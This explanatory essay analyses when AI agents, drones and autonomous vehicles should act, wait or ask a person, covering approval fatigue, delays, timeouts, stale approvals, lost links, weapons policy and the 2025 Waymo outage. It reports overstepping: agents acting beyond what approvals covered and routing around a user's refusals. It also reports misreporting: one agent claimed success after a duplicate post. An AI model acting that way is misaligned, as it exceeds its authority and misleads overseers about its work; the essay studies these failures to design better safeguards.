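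In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people rarely err when the stakes are high, but the testers also made high-stakes mistakes. The model assumes that people can see the stakes, which approval requests often don't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action had gone through automatically, in some cases because users had turned off approval to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

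Researchers call this decline in attention approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners said they had given up reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. One had refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit they had tried to set.

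The study warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. This is a serious problem for a competence-aware system, which would treat a tired person's approvals as evidence that it can do more alone. The system's safeguard is to ask permission before trying a higher level of autonomy, but this doesn't solve the problem because the same person may approve that request out of habit too. A designer could instead have the system learn from the outcomes of its actions, or insert harmless test requests that the person should refuse.

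Operators of physical systems may have only seconds to decide. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) considers an imaginary assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If a controller can't understand a recommendation in time, they may accept it anyway, or learn to ignore the assistant. Similarly, a drone that sends its operator a full sensor log and asks whether to continue has technically deferred, but the operator may have no time to use the log.

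People seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of requests for individual permissions but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The gap suggests that users are more willing to reject a whole plan than one command among many. It doesn't measure how well they detect danger, because most individual requests are probably harmless and users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

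An automated check can reduce the number of requests, and in Anthropic's experiment it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It did somewhat worse on harder cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

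Anthropic says that the check is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. But a person can't review carefully if they also have to approve every routine command. The database agent's developer is more likely to notice a wrong deletion if it is one of three requests that day, and if the request shows that a service connected to the database yesterday.

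## When results and replies arrive late

The developer may take hours to answer a request for approval, and a deletion that was safe when the agent asked may no longer be safe by then. A system's observations may also arrive late, and its actions may take effect late. The inspection drone can face all three delays at once, because its camera images take a moment to process, its motors take time to respond, and its operator may be looking at another screen.

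Late observations and late effects pose much the same problem. If the drone's images are two steps old, a command issued now acts on a scene two steps later than the one in the picture. The same is true if the images are current but commands take effect two steps later. Valensi, Derman and colleagues call the two delays functionally equivalent in *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (2024). A person's late reply is different because it may reveal what they want or permit, which a system can't work out by predicting how the world will change.

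### Acting on an old picture of the world

Researchers often describe step-by-step choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. It assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. A system that sees only an old state lacks this information, because its actions since then have changed the state.

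A delayed Markov decision process solves this by treating the last known state, together with the actions taken since then, as the new state. With a delay of Δ steps, the new state at time t is

x(t) = (s(t − Δ), a(t − Δ), a(t − Δ + 1), …, a(t − 1)),

where s is a state and a is an action. For example, if the drone last saw itself 10 metres from a pier and has since sent three commands to move one metre closer, it is probably about 7 metres away, give or take the wind. The best policy for the new process is also the best possible policy under the delay.

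The number of new states grows exponentially with the delay. With S original states, A actions and a delay of Δ steps, there are S × A^Δ new states. A drone with 1,000 possible positions and 5 commands has 5,000 new states with a one-step delay, about 3 million with five steps, and nearly 10 billion with ten. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) notes that the method works when delays are constant or bounded, but that the larger input can slow learning.

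In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023) separate the difficulty of learning from that of planning. Planning with a constant delay is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Learning is easier because a delay doesn't change how each action affects the world, so the system can learn these effects from late observations. Chen and colleagues prove that the performance lost while learning need not grow exponentially with the delay.

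Many of the new states are also redundant. A drone that moves left and then up ends in the same place as one that moves up and then left. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, merge histories that imply the same belief about the present. If every action has a predictable effect, the merged set is no larger than the original set of states, however long the delay. If the effects are partly random, two histories rarely imply exactly the same belief, so the method merges similar ones, with a limited loss of performance.

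### One step too late

A longer delay doesn't always do more harm. If the system knows where it started and its actions have predictable effects, it can calculate the present state exactly, so the delay does no harm. Chen and colleagues also construct an example in which one extra step of delay matters a great deal.

The example has two states and two actions. The system starts in one of the states at random and stays there until the only step that offers a reward. A different action earns the reward in each state. With a delay of d steps, the system learns its starting state just in time to choose the right action, so it can always earn the reward. With a delay of d + 1 steps, it has to choose before it learns the state, so any choice is right only half the time.

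Chen and colleagues chose this case to show that such sharp drops are possible, so it isn't evidence of how often they occur. It does show that a designer needs to compare a delay with the time left before the next irreversible step. A report that takes ten minutes arrives in time for a step an hour away but too late for one nine minutes away.

### Delays that vary

Network delays change from one message to the next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020) measured these delays over WiFi between a computer and a flying robot. They proposed adding the delays to the state so that the system can account for how old its information is. Observations can also arrive out of order. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) shows why the latest observation may not be enough in that case, when each one reveals only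 part of the situation.

A common way to handle delayed observations in robotics is to hold still until they arrive. *Homeward* (2026) compares a simulated robot that holds still for 0.25 seconds at each decision with one that keeps moving and acts on observations that are 0.25 seconds old. The second robot can plan from a position it has already left and repeat movements it has already made. Holding still avoids these errors, but objects around the robot keep moving while it waits.

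A system can also treat every delay as if it were the longest possible one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose such an agent in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*. If the maximum delay is 20 steps and an observation arrives after one, the agent holds it for another 19. This makes the delay constant, so existing methods for constant delays work without changes. On a simulated running task, the agent scored 5,584 with a maximum delay of 5 steps and 3,727 with a maximum of 20, compared with 8,608 for an ordinary agent without delays.

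Lee and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that their agent is the best on every task. In a pole-balancing task with a maximum delay of 20 steps, their agent scored 567, while a method that predicted the current state from old observations scored 934. Holding back recent information can hurt performance when a system has to react quickly and its predictions are good.

Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, call waiting out the worst-case delay "overly conservative". Their agent doesn't know how long a message will take to arrive, so it sends a table of actions with one row for each possible arrival time. If the message arrives after three steps, the machine receiving it uses the third row. The later entries in that row are the actions it takes if the next message is late or lost.

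With delays recorded on a university library's WiFi, this method scored 8,369 on a simulated running task, about twice the best alternative's 4,159. It came first in 14 of the 15 main comparisons. But in these tests, Wikman and colleagues set the alternatives to assume the worst-case delay. When they also tried shorter assumed delays, their method came first in 15 of 25 comparisons. It is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and it works best when each delay is similar to the one before. A designer should therefore measure the actual delays before choosing between these methods.

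### How long to wait for a reply

Suppose the database agent has already sent its question, and each hour of waiting costs 1. Deleting now is worth pG − (1 − p)L, as before. If a truthful reply will arrive after t hours and settle the matter, waiting is worth pG − t. Waiting is therefore better than deleting now while

t < (1 − p)L.

At p = 0.97 and L = 190, the agent should wait up to 0.03 × 190 = 5.7 hours. If the developer can undo a wrong deletion, reducing L to 20, the limit falls to 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes. The limit is shorter because a mistake would do much less harm, even though the agent is just as confident.

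When the agent would otherwise decline, an answer is worth at most pG. The longest worthwhile wait is therefore the value of a perfect answer divided by the loss per hour of waiting.

| Probability that the candidate is right | Longest wait if an error costs 190 | Without a reply | Longest wait if an error costs 20 | Without a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 hours | Decline | 5 hours | Decline |
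| 0.90 | 9 hours | Decline | 2 hours | Delete |
| 0.97 | 5.7 hours | Delete | 36 minutes | Delete |
| 0.99 | 1.9 hours | Delete | 12 minutes | Delete |

These limits assume that the agent knows when the reply will arrive. Usually it doesn't, so it has to decide repeatedly whether to keep waiting, which is known as an optimal stopping problem. It can't recover the hours already spent, so it should consider only what further waiting will bring. At p = 0.97, a reply is worth 5.7, so waiting one more hour is worthwhile if the chance of a reply in that hour is above 1 / 5.7, or about 18%.

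Looking one hour ahead works well if a reply becomes less likely the longer the silence lasts. It fails if the developer is asleep and will answer at 9 a.m. At 4 a.m. a reply within the hour is very unlikely, but the agent should still wait, because waiting until 9 costs 5 and the answer is worth 5.7. At 3 a.m. the wait would cost 6, so the agent should delete the database if it already has permission. If the agent was asking for permission, it may not treat silence as approval, however long it lasts.

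### Keeping an option open

Waiting is valuable here because the system can still delete the database an hour from now, but it can't undo a deletion. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for developments that would permanently alter a natural environment, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Comparing the average results of two choices as if the decision had to be final today overrates the irreversible one.

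At p = 0.97, a single comparison favours deleting the database now, which is worth 4. But if the reply will arrive in an hour, keeping the database until then is worth 9.7 − 1 = 8.7. The option to decide later is worth 5.7 before subtracting the loss from waiting, the same as the answer. If an error loses only 20, the option is worth 0.6, and if errors can be undone without loss, it is worth nothing. These values are all averages, so the agent doesn't have to dislike risk for the results to hold.

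This argument favours preserving choices, which isn't always the same as doing nothing. A drone that hovers until its battery is low may lose the option of flying home, and a traveller who waits may lose the last seat. In such cases, acting and waiting both close off options. Keeping an option open has this kind of value only if there is a realistic prospect of learning something.

### When waiting loses

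A deadline can make a late answer nearly worthless. In the earlier example of the full storage account, failed backups count as −20. If the backups start at midnight and p = 0.90, deleting just before midnight is worth −10, as before. Missing the backups and getting a reply later is worth 9 − 20 = −11, minus 1 for each further hour. An agent with permission to delete should therefore wait for a reply until shortly before midnight, then delete if none has come, leaving enough time for the deletion to free the space.

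Opportunities can disappear without a fixed deadline. Suppose an agent wants to buy a non-refundable ticket, with the same payoffs as the database and p = 0.97, but there is a 10% chance each hour that the ticket sells out. After t hours, waiting is worth

9.7 × 0.9^t − t,

compared with 4 for buying now. The longest worthwhile wait falls from 5.7 hours to about three. A designer who includes the cost of the delay but not the chance of losing the ticket will make the agent wait nearly twice as long as it should.

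Sometimes the information never comes. Suppose the developer answers 80% of questions after two hours and never answers the rest. At p = 0.97, an agent that stops waiting after two hours and then deletes gets

0.80 × (9.7 − 2) + 0.20 × (4 − 2) = 6.56

on average, which is better than the 4 from acting at once. Without the two-hour limit, the agent would wait forever in the other 20% of cases. It should therefore set a limit when it asks and decide then what it will do if nobody replies. The limit should reflect how quickly this developer usually answers, and the agent can often do other work in the meantime to reduce the cost of waiting.

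### Repeating an action after a timeout

A timeout means a program received no response within a set period. The request may never have arrived, the action may have succeeded but its response was lost, or the action may still be in progress. An agent that treats every timeout as a failure and retries can pay a bill twice.

Checking whether an action succeeded before retrying it helps, but it doesn't always prevent duplicates. In a test in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. The first attempt timed out, so the agent listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement, and published it again. The first attempt was still on its way when the agent checked, and it went through later, leaving two announcements. The agent reported that it had completed the task.

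In another run, the same model posted to Mastodon with an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The post succeeded but the response timed out, and a second attempt with the same key didn't create a duplicate. These individual runs illustrate how the failures happen, but they don't show how common they are.

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a database by its unique identifier is usually idempotent, because the database is already gone by the second request. "Delete the oldest database" isn't, because a second request would delete the next oldest one.

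Without a key, the usual action threshold applies. The worse a duplicate payment would be compared with a missing one, the surer the agent must be that the first attempt failed before retrying. A reliable key makes duplicate requests harmless, so the agent can retry even when it has no idea whether the first attempt succeeded.

The key works only if the agent reuses it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other models in the GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time. The tasks were synthetic, but the difference is a good reason to have ordinary software, not the model, create and reuse the key.

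If a service doesn't support keys, the agent should wait longer than the service's maximum processing time, check whether the action happened, and retry only if it didn't. If the maximum is unknown and a duplicate would do serious harm, the agent should tell the user that the result is uncertain rather than report success or failure.

### Acting on a stale approval

Suppose the developer approves the deletion of staging-1 at 10 a.m. because nobody has used it since March. A test team connects to it at noon. The agent deletes it at 4 p.m. with the developer's approval, but the reason for that approval no longer holds.

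Security researchers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) explains that an agent normally operates as if nothing changes between its actions, but an attacker or an unrelated process may change something in between. The system's own operation can also cause the change. *Approved Too Late* (2026) considers systems that adjust themselves while running, and distinguishes between an action being acceptable when someone checks it and the approval still being valid when the system carries out the action. For example, a drone that requests approval to fly past a crane may drift closer to the crane before the approval arrives.

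The simplest remedy is to cancel an approval if anything about the database has changed, but this also blocks harmless actions. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent about to put a saved copy of some data into use. An update to the copy's audit record and a failed validation both change its version number, so a version check stops the agent in both cases, although only the failed validation makes the copy unsafe. Zheng and colleagues instead check the facts the action depends on at the moment of the write.

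For the database, this means checking whether anyone has connected since the approval and ignoring changes to its description. The check and the deletion should be a single operation, such as "delete staging-1 if nobody has connected since March". If the agent checks and deletes in separate steps, somebody can connect in between.

Rechecking the facts doesn't help if the approval never covered the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, even though nothing had changed since it was given. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed. Advisories aren't a random sample of failures, but an expiry time alone would have left most of these problems in place.

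An approval should therefore name the exact action, the facts it depends on and its expiry time. The service that makes the change should check these when it carries out the action. In tests by Santos-Grueiro, services that did this refused actions whose approval had lapsed after an earlier check. When there was no signal that something had changed, all five models mostly completed tasks with unauthorised effects, even when they could have checked for changes themselves.

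Stale replies also weaken the case for a long wait. The 5.7-hour limit holds only if the answer settles the matter, and an answer based on facts that are hours old may not. The agent may have to check again or ask a second question, and it should allow for that when it decides how long to wait.

### Putting irreversible steps last

An agent can get every approval in time and still do its steps in the wrong order. For example, a travel agent program might cancel a flight before it has found a replacement. Suppose the database agent has to create a new database, move a service to it, and delete the old one. In 10% of cases, it can't create the new database because the account has reached its limit. If it deletes the old database first, each of those cases leaves the service with no database, a loss of 190, so the expected loss is 19. If it creates the new one first, a failure leaves the old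 one running and the agent only forgoes a gain of 10, so the expected loss is 1.

A good order is to make the read-only checks first, then take the steps the agent can undo, and then the irreversible ones. When moving a service to a new database, the agent should confirm that the service works with it before deleting the old one, so that it can switch the service back if the move fails.

A later step may be possible when the agent checks it but not when the agent reaches it. For example, another traveller may take the last window seat between the check and the cancellation. Where it can, the agent should reserve the seat, or book the new flight before cancelling the old one. This may mean paying for two tickets for a while, but it is worthwhile if the extra cost is smaller than the expected loss from having no flight.

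When a task has two irreversible steps, they can't both come last, so the agent should consider how likely each is to fail and how much harm the other would do on its own. If booking a seat often fails and cancelling another almost never does, the agent should try the booking first. If either step could leave the user much worse off without the other, the agent should look for a service that carries out both or neither. If there isn't one, it should ask the user before starting.

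## When the communication link fails

An operator can answer the inspection drone's questions before it moves and stop it when it starts to go wrong. A failing radio link removes both kinds of help, and the two losses have opposite effects on the drone's threshold for acting.

Suppose the drone could get better pictures of a crack by flying through the gap between a bridge pier and the crane. Flying through is worth 10 if the gap is clear and −190 if the drone hits the crane's arm. Staying back is worth 0. Asking the operator whether the gap is clear subtracts 2 from the result, mostly because hovering drains the battery.

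### When a reply may never come

With a perfect link, the drone should ask when p, the probability that the gap is clear, is between 0.20 and 0.989, as in the database example. Now suppose a truthful answer gets through with probability q, and otherwise the drone does what it would have done without asking.

If p is below 0.95, an unanswered drone stays back. Asking is then worth qpG − c, which is better than staying back when

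p > c / (qG).

If p is above 0.95, an unanswered drone goes ahead. The answer helps only when it gets through and the gap is blocked, so asking is better than going ahead when q(1 − p)L > c, which means

p < 1 − c / (qL).

| Probability of a reply | Ask if p is above | Go ahead without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.989 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.979 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.965 |
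| 0.2 | Never ask | 0.95 |

As the link gets worse, the range of p in which the drone should ask narrows from both ends. Over a perfect link, it should ask at both p = 0.985 and p = 0.30. If only half its questions get answers, it should go ahead at 0.985 and stay back at 0.30 without asking. Once q, the chance of getting an answer, falls below about 0.21, asking is never worthwhile, because a perfect answer is worth at most 9.5 and 0.21 × 9.5 is about 2, the penalty for asking. The threshold for acting is then 0.95, the same as for a drone with no operator.

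These thresholds apply only if the drone already has permission for the approach, since silence doesn't count as approval. An operator who expects to lose contact can give permission in advance, with conditions such as "only if the crane is parked and the wind is light".

A designer should measure q, the probability that a question gets an answer, in the places where the drone will ask. A link that works for 99% of a flight may fail behind a concrete pier, where the drone makes its close approaches. The drone may do better to move before asking. Suppose only 30% of questions get answers behind the pier, while flying into the open guarantees an answer but raises the deduction for asking from 2 to 5. At p = 0.90, an answer is worth 9, so asking from behind the pier is worth 0.3 × 9 − 2 = 0.7, and flying out to ask is worth 9 − 5 = 4.

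### When nobody can correct a mistake

The operator can also watch the pictures and stop the drone as it drifts towards the crane. Suppose stopping it limits the loss from a blocked gap to 40, which covers a damaged propeller and an abandoned flight. If the drone can't ask first, its action threshold is 40 / (10 + 40) = 0.80. When the link fails and nobody can stop the drone, the loss returns to 190 and the threshold rises to 0.95.

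A working link usually allows both questions and corrections. With a loss of 40, asking is better than going ahead until p reaches 1 − 2 / 40 = 0.95. The drone should therefore act on its own above 0.95 whether it has a perfect link or none, because the effects of losing questions and losing corrections cancel exactly in this example.

| Loss when the operator can intervene | Bar for acting alone with a working link | Bar with no link |
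|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Losing the link should make the drone more cautious if the operator could have prevented most of the damage, and readier to act alone if the operator could have prevented little of it. There is no general rule that a system should become bolder or more careful without a link. Similarly, in the off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, more communication could make an agent defer either more or less.

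Losing the link still does harm when the threshold for acting stays the same. At p = 0.90, the drone asks if the link is working, for an expected value of 7, but stays back and gets 0 if the link is down.

A link can also fail in one direction. If the pictures reach the operator but commands don't reach the drone, the operator can watch a collision but can't stop it. The drone can't detect this from its own outgoing signal. It needs a regular signal from the operator's station, and when that signal stops, it should assume that nobody can correct it. If commands get through half the time, the expected loss from a blocked gap is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 190 = 115, and the threshold without asking is 0.92.

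An onboard distance sensor that halts the drone one metre from any obstacle also limits the damage, and it works without a link. Flying slowly helps when commands arrive late, since a drone moving at 0.5 metres per second travels only one metre during a two-second delay.

### When information stops arriving

The link may also carry information the drone needs, such as the crane operator's reports of the arm's position. When that information stops arriving, the action threshold stays the same but p falls.

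Suppose the last report put the probability p that the gap is clear at 0.98, and the arm has a 1% chance of moving into the gap each minute. After three minutes without a report, p is 0.98 × 0.99³, or about 0.951, so the drone may still go ahead. After four minutes, p is about 0.941, and the drone should stay back. If the drone keeps using 0.98 until the next report, it will go ahead even after an hour without one.

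The drone can regain some confidence by pointing its camera at the crane, but the camera can't show that the crane will start work at two o'clock. Interference that cuts the radio link may also disrupt satellite navigation, making the drone less certain of its position when the operator can no longer tell it that it is drifting.

### Withdrawing permissions quickly and restoring them slowly

In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Burak Oktenli gives the example of a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area before it attacks, facing several of these problems at once. It loses its datalink, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys obscure its sensors. Its software correctly blocks it from attacking. But when the link flickers back or a clean position fix arrives, software that treats recovery as the reverse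 of failure immediately allows the attack again.

Oktenli proposes an asymmetric rule: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." If a condition that an action requires stops holding, the system loses permission for that action at once. It regains permission only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these.

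The rule prevents what he calls permission flapping. With a single threshold of 0.95, a drone whose confidence moves between 0.94 and 0.96 would keep gaining and losing permission. Engineers avoid this in other machines with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that it doesn't switch constantly around 20. The drone could likewise lose permission below 0.95 and regain it only above 0.98.

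Probability gives another reason for a slow return. Suppose the drone believes there is an 80% chance that interference is still affecting its position readings. An unaffected receiver gives clean-looking readings 95% of the time, and an affected one gives them 30% of the time. If the readings are otherwise independent, the probability that the receiver is working properly is

- 0.44 after one clean reading
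- 0.71 after two
- 0.89 after three
- 0.96 after four.

A drone that needs to be 95% sure of its receiver should therefore wait for four clean readings in a row. If it judged each reading separately, it would regain permission after one clean reading. A system that kept a well-calibrated probability over its whole history would recover slowly without any special rule, but many systems don't keep one, so the asymmetric rule is useful.

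The calculation fails against an opponent who can produce clean readings at will. If an affected receiver also gave clean readings 95% of the time, then no number of them would change the drone's estimate, and rightly so. The drone would need another kind of evidence, such as a camera fix on a known landmark. This is a good reason for Oktenli to include independent confirmation and operator input alongside persistence.

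He would have designers do four things before a system goes into use:

1. List what must be true for each type of action, such as navigating, tracking a target or attacking it.
2. Write separate rules for losing a permission and for regaining it.
3. Tie each restored permission to the evidence behind it, so that it lapses if the target track or the software changes.
4. Attack the recovery rule in tests, for example with pulsed jamming, and plot which permissions the system holds over time.

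Oktenli does not propose one waiting time for every system. A short-range defence against a mass attack may have only seconds, while a munition near civilians can wait much longer. If the link has really recovered, a long wait is a form of over-abstention. Oktenli argues for the rule but reports no trial of it, so it is not known how much harm it would prevent or how many useful actions it would delay.

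Immediate withdrawal can also be risky once an action has begun. A drone halfway through the gap may be safer if it continues than if it stops beside the crane. A drone that loses the link before entering the gap should therefore lose permission to enter, while one already inside should follow a separate rule for getting out.

### What the US directive on autonomous weapons requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the inspection drone. The directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time frame, area and other limits consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

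A weapon that loses its communication link may continue if it can still finish within its limits. Once it can no longer keep within them, it has to stop, because it can't get further input.

The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a rule for lost communications. It applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If communications degraded or failed, such a weapon could not select and attack new targets by itself. The 2023 version leaves out the sentence containing this rule, but that may have changed little in practice. Under the 2012 version, senior officials could already approve a weapon that fell outside the rule, before development and again before use. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact still seems to fit the 2023 definition of an autonomous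 weapon, and most of those need the same two rounds of approval.

The directive also recognises that holding back can be a failure. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not "never engaging targets".

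According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but armed forces use them as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy alone. If a limit exists only in an operator's instructions, a failed link may cut off the person applying it, so a designer who wants the limit to hold during an outage has to build it into the weapon.

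The directive's wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days from 5 June to update it. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to ask what would protect service members and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

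### Could jamming create a safe area for an enemy?

If a weapon loses its permission to attack whenever its evidence degrades, an enemy can create a sanctuary by jamming it continuously. Oktenli raises this objection to his own proposal and replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors, navigation and communications. He adds that a weapon that keeps its full permissions under jamming hasn't defeated the jamming and is acting on worse evidence.

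He recommends deciding in advance what a weapon can still do in a degraded state. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, track a target, relay data or return to a safe area. Or it might keep permission to attack certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree. In *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, Pilling (2015) lists the ability to keep working without contact, perhaps less well, as one of the military attractions of autonomy.

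This reply reduces the advantage of jamming but doesn't remove it. A target that is tracked but not fired on is still safer than it was before the jamming. Whether to accept this depends on what happens if the weapon doesn't fire. If a defensive system doesn't fire during an attack, the people it protects may be killed, so its threshold for firing should be lower. A munition searching for a parked vehicle near a village can usually come back later. The objection therefore rules out using the same response to jamming for every weapon.

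Oktenli makes a stronger point about intermittent jamming, which can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. If one reading without interference restores a weapon's full permission to attack, an enemy can choose when the weapon may attack by pausing the jamming. Restoring permission slowly prevents this, though an enemy who knows the waiting time can still interrupt the wait by jamming again just before it ends.

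In another essay for the Modern War Institute, he argues that a system should pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action, and abort if authorisation hasn't arrived by then. This suits a missile strike, where not acting leaves the target as it was, but works less well for a drone with a failing battery, which has to do something else if it aborts.

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel raises an objection to any weapon that can decline orders. He argues that such a weapon can prevent an unlawful attack without its operator having chosen to follow the law, which weakens the operator's agency, though he accepts that the practical result may be the same. The objection has less force after a link fails, since the operator can't make a choice at that moment anyway, and even less if a commander chose the limits beforehand and understood them.

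### Choosing the fallback

Operators normally decide before take-off what a drone will do if it loses its communication link. This lost-link procedure starts when the drone has received no signal from the operator's station for a set time. Each of the usual options has its own dangers.

| Fallback | When it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | The link is likely to return soon | The battery runs down, or the drone drifts where satellite signals are weak |
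| Fly back to the launch point | The route is clear and the battery is sufficient | An obstacle is in the way, or the operator has moved |
| Land at once | The ground below is empty and level | The drone comes down on water, traffic or people |
| Continue the planned route | The route is simple and other aircraft expect it | Nobody can respond to something new |

A common return procedure makes the drone climb to a set height, fly straight back and land. The climb clears trees and buildings in open country, but a drone under a bridge would climb into the deck. It should first back out along the path it just flew, which was clear minutes earlier, and climb only when it is in the open. The operator should therefore choose a fallback for each part of the flight rather than one for the whole flight.

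The drone can also hover briefly and then fly back. As with a late reply, each extra minute of waiting is worthwhile only if the link is likely enough to return in that minute. However likely that is, the drone has to leave while it has enough battery to fly home, with a margin for headwind.

Other people need to know what the drone will do. A larger drone in controlled airspace can set its transponder to code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that it has lost its link. They can then keep other aircraft off its lost-link route, but this only helps if the drone follows that route. A slightly less efficient fallback may be safer if everyone nearby can predict it.

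SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation for road vehicles, calls the result of a successful fallback a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A Level 3 system can rely on a person to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the vehicle has to reach that condition by itself if nobody takes over. It might pull off the road or stop in its lane, depending on what it can still do.

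UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, sets out what a car should do when the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, and slows down within its lane at no more than about 4 metres per second squared. It may start sooner if there is a severe failure.

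At 60 km/h, the car travels about 167 metres during those 10 seconds and about 35 more while braking. At 130 km/h, which later amendments allow, the distances are about 361 and 163 metres. The car must therefore be able to drive safely for hundreds of metres after requesting help. Stopping is called "minimal" risk only because the alternatives looked worse. Slowing gradually gives drivers behind the car time to react, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is still a hazard.

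### Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars may also ask a person to confirm that they are making the safest choice. Remote "fleet response" staff answer these questions, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

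The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and Waymo acknowledges that slow replies added to the congestion in some cases. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars stopped before an intersection with their hazard lights blinking, and of others stopped in the middle while drivers swerved around them. Waymo then paused the service and instructed its cars to pull over and park.

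The cars' requests were reaching Waymo, but there were too many for its staff to answer quickly. Waymo doesn't attribute the delays to a failed network, but they affect a waiting car in much the same way as a poor link.

Suppose 20 people answer questions for 1,000 cars, and each answer takes 30 seconds. They can answer 2,400 questions an hour, more than enough if each car asks once an hour. If a power cut makes each car ask 12 times an hour, they can answer at most one in five of the 12,000 questions within the hour. With the drone's payoffs, asking would no longer be worthwhile at any probability. These figures are invented because Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car.

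The probability of a reply therefore depends on what the other cars are doing. A car that asks because it is slightly unsure delays the answer to one stuck in an intersection. Answering urgent questions first helps, as does answering a shared question only once. If someone confirms that a whole district has lost power, hundreds of cars no longer need to ask whether the signal in front of them is really dark.

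The harm from stopping also depended on where a car stopped. Suppose the payoffs for crossing are the same as the drone's, and waiting has a payoff of −2 at the stop line but −100 in the middle of the intersection. If any movement gets the car out of the way, the threshold for crossing from the line is 188 / 200 = 0.94, while the threshold for continuing from the middle is only 90 / 200 = 0.45. A car should therefore resolve uncertainty before it enters the intersection, and should rarely stop to ask once it is inside.

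Enough stopped cars can block a city. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, a number missing from Waymo's own account. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to the authority, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

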